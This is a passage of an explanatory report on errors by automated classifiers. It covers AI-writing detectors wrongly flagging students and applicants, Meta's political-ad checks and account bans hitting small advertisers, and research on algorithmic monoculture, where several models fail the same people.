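Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. They gave no separate rates for these groups, and the strict labels produced so few errors that a modest gap would have been hard to detect. Over all six cycles, 1,580 applicants submitted English test scores. If half of them applied in the early cycles, GPTZero's strictest setting would have wrongly flagged only about six. The results rule out a gap close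 to the one reported in 2023, but not a rate, say, one and a half times as high for one group. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many first-year students.

The last column shows how small errors add up over several essays. In the worst cycle, Pangram's looser setting wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays. If each applicant submitted five essays and the errors were independent, 13.2% of applicants would get at least one wrong flag, close to the actual 11.9%. The deadline for that cycle was the day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may have been right. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion would wrongly suspect many times more people than one that acts only on "AI".

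Free detectors vary far more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93.1% for a detector based on RoBERTa and 100% for Log-rank.

The highest rates probably reflect badly chosen thresholds more than bias. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures for another free detector, GLTR, which flagged 99.3% of a general collection of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. But a teacher who downloads a free detector probably won't change the threshold. Park and colleagues had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so their figures can't show unequal treatment. They did find that polishing the English didn't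 reliably reduce false positives. After a native-speaking editor revised the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 31.6%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Neither test included Turnitin, the detector in the English disputes described below. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's evidence about its own product, and a short reflective assignment can easily fall below the minimum.

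Other recent research still finds a gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detection systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. The paper also criticises this kind of research for looking only at who the writers are. The conditions under which people wrote the texts can also affect a detector's verdict, so they may explain part of the gap.

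Papers still cite figures from early detectors. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers in six experiments, compared with 3.2% for native writers. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cited the 61% figure from 2023 as evidence that detectors fail today. Neither number is close to what Isley and colleagues measured for GPTZero and Pangram.

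### Polishing with AI

In 2023, rewording by ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays look more human to detectors. Current detectors tend to flag human writing more often after an AI has reworded it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini improve the prose of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded versions and GPTZero flagged 38%.

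Their instructions allowed Gemini to rewrite freely, so the changes went beyond grammar corrections. But smaller changes can also trigger flags. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested human texts with only "extremely minor" edits by a language model, and Pangram flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. The tests used earlier versions of both products, so the rates may have changed.

Such a flag is correct if the university bans all AI assistance, but a false positive if it allows help with language. Neither study tested non-native writers separately, but research cited in *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) found that international students in the UK use AI mainly to overcome language barriers and meet academic conventions.

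A detector that is equally accurate on everyone's unaided writing can still wrongly flag one group more often than another. Suppose a university allows students to polish their essays with AI, and 40% of non-native students and 10% of native students do so. If the detector flags half of the polished essays and 0.1% of the others, it will wrongly flag about 20% of non-native students' legitimate essays and 5% of native students'. Testing the detector only on essays written before ChatGPT would miss this gap.

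Isley and colleagues' later data show why a difference in flag rates shouldn't be called bias before checking the rules on AI use. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme had banned AI, and the detector had made few errors on earlier essays, so most of the gap is probably because a larger share of international applicants used AI.

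### How much a flag proves

Suppose two groups of students each submit 1,000 essays. In each group, 100 essays are machine-written, and the detector catches 90 of them. The groups differ only in their false positive rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Machine-written essays flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 9 | 45 |
| Total flags | 99 | 135 |
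| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 33% |

A flag is wrong about one time in 11 in the first group and one time in three in the second. A misconduct panel that gives every flag equal weight will be too confident that flagged students in the second group cheated, and it can't correct for this unless somebody has measured the two rates. If fewer students cheated, a larger share of flags would be wrong in both groups.

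Students also submit many essays. If the errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag in the first group and a 64% chance in the second. Since a student's style changes slowly, a detector may instead flag the same few students repeatedly.

### From a flag to an accusation

In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published summaries of four complaints about AI misconduct cases. Aformeziem, a doctoral student at the University of Strathclyde, describes three of them.

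A university suspected an international student after Turnitin flagged their work. It called the student to a viva (an oral examination) without first showing them the evidence, and gave them no chance to submit mitigating evidence in writing. The student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed the rules allowed it as language support. The university dismissed this explanation without giving a reason. The ombudsman upheld the student's complaint in full.

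In another case, a student who spoke English as a second language told a viva panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI, so an uncertain detector score was now supported by a confession the student had not made. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

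The third student was autistic. Turnitin had flagged one of their earlier assignments, and the university had concluded that the student wrote it. After another flag, the university penalised the student, then cleared them when it reconsidered the case. The first mistaken flag should have made the university more cautious about the second, since the same writing style might have caused both.

All three students had trouble answering the original evidence. Plagiarism software shows the source that a student copied, so the student and the panel can compare the two texts, but a detector gives only a score, with no source to compare. The student can respond only with other evidence, such as drafts or notes, which many people don't keep.

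These cases can't show how often universities make such mistakes, because they come from the few students who took a complaint as far as the ombudsman. A successful complaint about procedure also doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay unaided. Only the autistic student's case comes close to a confirmed false positive. Turnitin's chief product officer has said that scores shouldn't be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings. Aformeziem writes that UK universities frequently use them that way, but gives no figures.

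### Dropping detectors

Some universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector, including the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. Aformeziem wants UK universities to stop treating detection scores as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated the tools. Hao opposes general bans on detectors, comparing them to banning cars because of accidents. He suggests that teachers compare take-home essays with supervised writing and use keystroke logs where they exist.

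Without a detector, teachers may rely on their own suspicions, which can be less reliable. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI-written than human-written, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time. If only a tenth of the essays had been AI-written, as in the example above, about four in five of the officers' suspicions would have been wrong. People who use language models every day can do much better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five of them misjudged only one of 300 articles, but universities can't assume that their staff have that skill.

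Suspicion can also do harm without a formal accusation. The admissions office in the study didn't use detectors or investigate applicants. But after adjusting for applicants' other qualities, Isley and colleagues found that each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6-point lower chance of admission, and that officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected. Some of the suspected applicants had presumably written every word themselves but had no formal chance to say so.

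Universities could instead assess all students partly through supervised writing, staged drafts or short oral examinations, so that students can show what they know without first coming under suspicion. Aformeziem concedes that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. At a university with thousands of essays to mark and a budget deficit, a detector will often look cheaper, partly because much of the harm from its errors falls on the students it wrongly flags.

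## Facebook's political ad checks and small advertisers

Facebook has to guess whether each advertiser wants to sell something or influence public opinion, much as AI-writing detectors predict from a text's wording who wrote it. A car dealer, a clinic or a food bank can lose an ad because Facebook mistakes it for a political one.

### The rule and the checks

Where Meta enforces its rules for ads about "social issues, elections or politics", advertisers must confirm their identity and location, declare each such ad and label it with the name of whoever paid for it. Meta keeps these ads in a public archive, the Ad Library, for seven years.

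Meta also looks for political ads that advertisers haven't declared. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) describes software that examines an ad's images, video, text, targeting and linked web page, along with some manual review. Meta blocks the undeclared ads it finds before they run, and can take others down later if its software or a user flags them. The advertiser can then complete the identity check, add the label and try again.

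Ads by candidates are fairly easy to define, but social-issue ads are harder because an ad about health or immigration counts only if it seeks to influence public opinion. Meta's guide for advertisers, *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, gives examples. A clinic may announce its new location, but "What's the future of public healthcare?" is a social-issue ad. A film about life in a refugee camp is acceptable, but "We must stand together and support refugees" isn't.

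A refugee charity might run political and nonpolitical ads in the same month with much of the same wording. A clinic's nonpolitical ad could also be flagged if it links to a page that calls for healthcare reform.

*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes an early test of whether Facebook mistakes other ads for political ones. In autumn 2018, six people tried to place 238 non-election ads on Facebook, including ads for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook blocked 10 of them, or 4.2%, and Google blocked none. The researchers chose subjects that a reviewer might mistake for politics, so the rate for ordinary ads was probably lower.

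### The 2022 audit

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test. Ads that Facebook considers non-political disappear from the Ad Library when they stop running, so the researchers aimed to copy the active ads every day from July 2020 to February 2021. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had each run at least one ad that Facebook counted as political. When they checked each ad again after 14 days, they found that Facebook had marked 72,678 of them as undeclared political ads.

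Three of the researchers then judged a random sample of 300 flagged ads from US advertisers, using Facebook's own definition.

| Verdict | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 166 | 55% |
| Political | 65 | 22% |
| No agreement | 69 | 23% |

The researchers put precision at 45%, counting every disputed flag as correct. If all of them were mistakes, precision would be 22%.

They also call the 55% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of non-political ads that were flagged, and it was far lower. If 55% of all 72,678 flags were mistakes, Facebook wrongly flagged about 40,000 of some 29.6 million non-political ads, or 0.14%. This estimate assumes that the same share of flags was wrong outside the US, and it leaves out every ad that Facebook blocked before it ran. An ordinary shop's ad was therefore very unlikely to be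 removed this way, even though any ad that was removed had probably broken no rule.

Of the 166 mistakes, 73 were ads for ordinary products or services, 24 concerned Covid-19 and 18 concerned other health topics. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a Las Vegas Ford dealer inviting people to look at its new models. Edelson told Michigan Public (2021) that part of the problem was Facebook's "rudimentary" use of keywords. The audit only partly supports this, because the researchers attributed just six mistakes to a likely keyword match, including one involving a shop called Mayors. They saw no obvious reason why Facebook had flagged the commercial ads.

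The disputed ads included six about food assistance. Three researchers using Facebook's definition couldn't agree on how to classify those six, so a food bank is unlikely to be sure which of its ads to declare.

Facebook reversed 1,413 takedowns during the study, about 2% of the researchers' estimate of roughly 67,000 mistakes. But that estimate includes ads Facebook flagged only after they had stopped running, and few advertisers would bother to appeal those decisions.

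To count the political ads Facebook missed, the researchers looked at pages that clearly belonged to candidates, parties and other political organisations, which must declare all their ads. These pages left 122,973 ads undeclared, and Facebook caught 6,010 of them, or 4.9%. The ads it missed made up about 1% of these pages' political ads in the US and 4.5% worldwide, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia.

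Le Pochat and colleagues concluded that Facebook's enforcement worked best in the US, but the error rate they used also depends on how many ads advertisers declare voluntarily. Among ads that political pages failed to declare, Facebook caught 3.7% in the US and about 5.0% elsewhere. The US error rate was low mainly because American political advertisers declared nearly all their ads.

Later research in Europe found similar problems. In *Beyond the Guidelines*, Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) used data that Meta provided under the Digital Services Act on ads in 16 EU countries. They found that more than 60% of the ads Meta had moderated as political fell outside its own guidelines, and that Meta had caught only an estimated 7.7% of undeclared political ads. *No Embargo In Sight*, by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, put the share caught at under 5% and found weaker enforcement in less widely spoken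 languages.

### Judging an ad by its advertiser

Le Pochat and colleagues recommend that Facebook pay more attention to who is advertising, for example by monitoring political pages more strictly. That should help catch politicians and could spare the Ford dealer. It would help much less with charities, because knowing that an advertiser is a charity doesn't settle whether a particular ad is political. On the median page about social issues, only a quarter of the ads were political.

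The audit's counts show how often Facebook flagged the ads that each type of page hadn't declared.

| Type of page | Undeclared ads | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.12 million | 6,010 | 4.9% |
| Social issues, including nonprofits | 1.15 million | 11,245 | 1.0% |
| Government | 0.60 million | 4,577 | 0.8% |
| Media | 11.52 million | 24,395 | 0.2% |
| Other, authorised to run political ads | 1.36 million | 11,073 | 0.8% |
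| Other, not authorised | 14.96 million | 15,378 | 0.1% |

Facebook flagged undeclared ads from social-issue pages nearly five times as often as those from media pages. The difference may not reflect error, since more of the social-issue pages' ads were presumably political. The researchers didn't break down their verdicts on the 300 ads by type of page, so the audit can't show whether Facebook made more mistakes on charities' ads.

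The data also can't show what share of small businesses Facebook wrongly flagged, because a single wrongful flag could bring a shop into the data, while shops that Facebook never flagged would normally be left out. The mistakes didn't affect only small firms. The 3,619 unauthorised pages with flagged ads in the last row ran an average of about 1,800 ads each.

The same error rate affects small and large advertisers differently. The median page in the audit ran fewer than six ads. If 0.14% of legitimate ads are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a shop with five ads has a 0.7% chance of at least one wrongful flag, while a company with 1,000 ads has a 75% chance. But the company loses only a thousandth of its ads to each mistake, whereas the shop loses a fifth. The company is also more likely to have somebody who has dealt with the problem before.

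### After Meta left the EU market

An EU regulation that took effect in October 2025 requires political ads to show who paid for them and how they target people, and limits that targeting. Meta called the requirements unworkable, and on 6 October it stopped accepting political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU (Meta, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025).

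An EU advertiser whose ad Meta wrongly classes as political therefore has to reword the ad or persuade Meta that it made a mistake; adding a label won't fix the problem. Meta still accepts labelled ads elsewhere, but US advertisers face a similar problem just before elections. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know* that Meta would block new political and social-issue ads in the final week before the midterms.

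Meta intends many of the refusals in the EU. Philea (2025), which represents European foundations, objected that the EU regulation doesn't cover charities' petitions, advocacy campaigns or appeals for donations, and that Meta had interpreted it too broadly. Philea may be right about the law, but a refusal is a false positive only if Meta's own policy would allow the ad, and a classifier that follows that policy will refuse a charity's call for refugee rights.

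Some of the clearest mistakes affected French publishers. CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reported that Meta refused neutral promotions for a gardening story, an article about Notre-Dame and the launch of a new magazine issue. Publishers also complained that they couldn't use headlines such as "Is socialism on the rise?", but Meta's guide lists that sentence as ineligible.

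Meta seems to have made some of these mistakes by judging the advertiser instead of the ad. Many publishers had spent months getting Meta's certification for political ads, thinking it would keep them within the EU rules. When the ban began, Meta automatically filtered out certified accounts, which left these publishers worse off for having tried to comply. The Catholic newspaper *La Croix* gave up its certification and got its ads back.

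The evidence on charities is thinner. The European Fundraising Association (2025) predicted that the ban would remove almost all civil society material from Meta's platforms, a prediction that now looks too pessimistic. Iternum Digital's *When Meta turns off the lights on NGO ads* reports that Meta often put fundraising and volunteer-recruitment ads in the banned category by mistake, and often approved them after manual review. Iternum is a Danish agency that sells advertising services to charities, so it has an interest in reassuring them, but it also has direct experience of the reviews.

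Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation, couldn't get any ads approved at first. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* reports that Faktograf changed its approach and managed to advertise again. Most of its ads about Croatian and European politics now get through, but Meta rejected all those for articles about Donald Trump's threats towards Greenland. Meta's policy bans ads about political figures, so those rejections may have been correct and some of the approvals may have been mistaken.

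The ban can also discourage people from submitting ads at all. In *Meta's New Ad Ban Made Me Rethink How We Tell Our Stories*, Ahmed (2025) described hesitating over whether to pay to promote an event at the nonprofit RNW Media, something she used to do without much thought. Counts of refused ads would not include ads that were never submitted.

Meanwhile, politicians have continued to advertise. SEE Check cites a study of 181 Facebook ads that 14 candidates from Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, placed in January 2026. Meta removed 19 of them. Most of the rest avoided party branding and promoted surveys or local events. The study may have missed ads that Meta blocked before they ran, so Meta could have caught a larger share than these figures suggest.

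Carolan (2026) reported that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political ads before Cyprus's parliamentary election in May, often through candidates' official accounts. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same problem in Ireland, where Meta rejected the ads once it knew about them. The ban seems to have worked better in Germany. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), only a few hundred ads naming three of the main parties got through over several months, and they reached few people.

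These results don't show how often Meta refuses legitimate ads. An ad that Meta blocks before it runs never appears in the Ad Library, so researchers can't repeat the 2022 audit on refusals.

### Suspended accounts and groups

Suspending a business's account can do more harm than refusing one ad, because the business can lose most of its customers rather than a single campaign. Meta warns in its guide that advertisers who repeatedly break the EU ban may permanently lose the ability to advertise. But Marie-Laure Gardaz, marketing director of the French magazine *XXI*, told CJR that a single flagged ad "paralyzes the entire account".

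From mid-2025, many people also reported suspensions unrelated to political ads. Perez (2025), in *Facebook Group admins complain of mass bans*, described complaints that Facebook had suspended thousands of groups in the US and elsewhere. Meta told the BBC that a "technical error" had caused some of these suspensions. It denied a wider problem, although users were also complaining of losing personal and business accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

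The effects on some small businesses were severe. The Guardian's *‘No clear explanation’* (2025) described Sam Enticknap, a makeup artist in Western Australia whose Instagram account had 48,000 followers. Meta suspended it without notice during her usual busy booking season, and three weeks later her phone had stopped ringing. In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the accounts of the English-teaching business she runs with her husband, which had nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and deception, then rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't ask for another review.

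Nobody has published a total for wrongful suspensions or lost income. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), but some of them may not have lost an account by mistake. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in July 2025 over sexualised content involving children. If even 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly accused 6,350 account holders of a serious offence.

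Meta argues that AI is reducing these errors. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said in July 2026 that its new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the *New York Times* asked about, so those cases are poor evidence against the new tools.

A 13% improvement would be worthwhile, but it would still leave 870 mistakes for every 1,000 that people made. The users affected could also be worse off than before if software handles their appeals and repeats the error. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, who wrote that suspended users often find the appeal process "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

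### Getting a mistake corrected

Any advertiser can appeal a rejected ad through Meta's support site. In its guide, Meta also suggests contacting a "client partner" at the company, but this only helps advertisers that have one, presumably the bigger spenders. According to the Annapurna Express, users who want to speak to a human reviewer often need Meta Verified, a paid subscription.

CJR found that larger media companies coped better with the EU ban. *La Croix*, which belongs to the long-established Bayard group, appealed and got some of its blocked ads restored. *XXI*, which has a smaller owner, had to halt its campaigns. Two cases aren't enough to prove that size made the difference, since the publishers' ads and account histories may also have differed.

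Appeals need to be fast because the median political ad in the 2022 audit ran for less than three days. An appeal that takes a week, as the Hansons' did, would come too late for a shop's weekend sale or a charity's event even if it succeeded. A large advertiser can run its other ads in the meantime and have its marketing staff handle the appeal, but a shop owner has to write it while also running the shop.

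Large organisations can also afford to reach people in other ways. *XXI*'s owner now pools marketing expertise across its five publications and is looking to Reddit as an alternative. *Vert*, a small French environmental outlet, found it cheaper to work with popular social media creators, and one collaboration drew nearly four million views. But CJR judged that platforms such as LinkedIn and TikTok lack Meta's scale and suit publishers' audiences less well. A makeup artist who finds most of her clients on Instagram has even fewer options, especially if she can no longer contact her followers.

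Hiring a lawyer over a single ad is rarely worthwhile, because an hour of the lawyer's time can easily cost more than the campaign. A company with its own lawyers can at least send a formal complaint. EU users can also turn to Appeals Centre Europe, but it could examine few suspensions because Meta seldom gave it the content.

Press attention has sometimes got accounts restored when nothing else did. After hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the New York group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened. Meta also reversed some bans after the BBC raised them. News outlets can take up only a few such cases, and they are more likely to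 choose influencers with large followings than small businesses with few followers.

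## Systems that share a model and fail the same people

A business that Facebook wrongly bans can still advertise on Google, unless Google's system makes the same mistake. Two systems may fail the same people because their operators bought them from the same vendor, trained them on the same data or consult the same outside list. SURBL, whose listing apparently led Gmail to flag WinRed links, is one such list.

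Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Some also use the term for systems that only share parts. Most of this research concerns hiring, where a few vendors serve many employers. Hiring matters more to people than sorting email does and works differently, so not all the conclusions apply to sorting email.

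### How a more accurate algorithm can make a market worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Which firm hires first is random. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement, but if both firms use it, they get the same list.

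A hypothetical example with two strong candidates and one weak one shows what can go wrong. The table lists how often each method puts the weak candidate in each place.

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own ranking | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| The algorithm | 0% | 48% | 52% |

Each of the two strong candidates is equally likely to rank above the other, and the firms' own rankings are independent. A firm hiring alone would pick the weak candidate 20% of the time using its own judgement and never using the algorithm. With two firms, each firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate depends on what its rival does.

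| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 22% | 25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 9.6% | 24% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of a bad hire then rises from 22% to 24%. The firm that hires second must take the second name on the shared list, which is the weak candidate 48% of the time. A fresh ranking would put the weak candidate above the remaining strong one only 30% of the time.

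Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the losses they calculated were small. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own judgement. In a case with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, everyone gains from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

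These results concern the average quality of decisions. A market can do well on average while the same few people lose out every time.

### Measuring how often everyone fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, expressed outcome homogenisation, the tendency of several systems to fail the same people, as a ratio. For *k* systems with failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the ratio is:

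*H* = P(all *k* systems fail the person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

If three systems each fail 5% of people independently, all three would be expected to fail the same 125 people in a million. If all three actually fail the same 10,000 in a million, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 80. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance predicts.

The seven AI-writing detectors in the 2023 study had a ratio of at least six on the TOEFL essays.

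The highest possible ratio depends on how accurate the systems are. Three identical systems that each fail 5% of people have a ratio of 400, while three that each fail 30% have a ratio of about 11, although in both cases anyone failed by one system is also failed by the other two. The ratio also depends on what counts as a failure. Bommasani and colleagues allow either an error or a rejection to count, because hiring often has no agreed right answer. For spam filters, counting rejections would produce a high ratio even if every filter worked perfectly, since they would all block the same spammers. An auditor who wants to measure shared errors has to count only legitimate senders.

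### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether systems with shared components are more likely to fail the same people. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models, which predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from the records of different people drawn from the same population.

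In this and similar experiments, the two versions had nearly identical error rates, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew. On the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the problem.

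The results for shared models were mixed. The researchers used foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. For photographs of celebrities, they built pairs of classifiers that detected earrings and necklaces in one of three ways:

- They trained both classifiers from scratch.
- They left a foundation model called CLIP unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it for each task, a method called probing.
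- They adjusted all of CLIP's parameters separately for each task, a method called fine-tuning.

Training from scratch produced the most shared failures, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. The researchers had expected probing to produce the most and training from scratch the fewest. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned the quirks of one collection of photographs, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of images.

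In a test on four text tasks, including hate speech detection, probing again produced more shared failures than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change all of the foundation model's parameters, but a method that left 99.92% of them unchanged produced about as many shared failures. So the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how often systems will fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this research as evidence that widespread use of one foundation model makes exclusion worse, but these results don't support a conclusion that strong.

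### Commercial systems over three years

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied systems that companies were selling. They used results from 2020 to 2022 in which products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ were tested on eleven public datasets. The tasks were to recognise a spoken command, the emotion on a face or the sentiment of a text, and three products attempted each one.

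On all eleven datasets, all three products failed on the same item more often than would be expected by chance. The table shows five of the datasets. Its last three columns are calculated from the published failure rates, and rounding makes the two largest ratios very approximate.

| Task and dataset | Failure rates | All three failed | Chance | Ratio | Best product's failures that the others shared |
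|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |
| Spoken commands, AMNIST | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 200 | 13% |
| Sentiment, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |
| Facial emotion, RAFDB | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 | 54% |

The ratio is about 65 times as high for FLUENT as for RAFDB, but on both datasets, when the most accurate product failed, the other two also failed a little over half the time. The last column is more useful than the ratio for somebody deciding whether to try another product.

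Better products didn't help these people much. When one company's product improved from one year to the next, items that both of the others had failed made up 27% of those it could have improved on, but only 10% of the improvement on average. Between 2020 and 2021, for example, Amazon's product gained a net 303 correct answers on the WAIMAI texts. It fixed 78 that the other two products had also got wrong, but began to fail on another 78 that they got wrong too, so the number of texts that all three got wrong didn't change.

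Human experts can share errors too. In a separate test on 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists shared more of their errors than two AI models did. But for the darkest skin tones, both models failed on the same image about 8 percentage points more often than chance predicts, while for the lightest they did so slightly less often than chance. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing the models with people could therefore produce more shared errors overall but spread them more evenly across patients.

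Toups and colleagues couldn't establish why the commercial products failed together, because the companies disclose so little about how they built them.

### Language models from different companies

Many organisations now build filters and screening tools on language models, and different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions. One comparison covered 71 models and used questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

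Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even across different companies and designs. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's better models make fewer mistakes and have a larger share of them in common.

The researchers then had 20 models score 60 résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

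The results were different when each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because favoured candidates received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Using different models gives people more chances, but people with the time to send many applications benefit most. If employers ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. If all employers used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely to find one.

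### Whether some cases are just hard

Systems can fail together without sharing any components if some items are difficult for all of them. Suppose three independently built spam filters each wrongly block 5% of legitimate messages, with each blocking 41% of the hardest tenth and 1% of the rest. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each of those two groups, all three will block the same message about 0.7% of the time, which is about 55 times the rate if every message were equally hard.

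Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of multiple-choice answers with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some pairs of models turned out to agree slightly less than expected. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the earlier one.)

But to make this correction, the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all failed as hard. The similarity reappeared once the researchers added models from other companies. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when nearly all the available systems are alike.

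How hard a case is also depends on who is judging it. Toups and colleagues found that the emotion-recognition products were more likely to fail together on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way. A harmless post in African American English may be hard for every classifier trained on data with little of the dialect, yet easy for the people who speak it.

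The sender is blocked whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why the filters fail together. If they use the same blocklist, an operator can stop using it or have the entry corrected. If the message really is ambiguous, separately built filters will probably block it too.

### When an arbitrary mistake becomes a wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman ask whether a person has a moral complaint against a bad algorithm. They call a decision arbitrary if the rule behind it serves the decision-maker's aims poorly. In their example, a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces.

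They argue that one such manager wrongs nobody. An employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. A rejected applicant may have a complaint if the manager broke a promise or discriminated by race, but then the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination. The applicant can also try an employer with different tastes.

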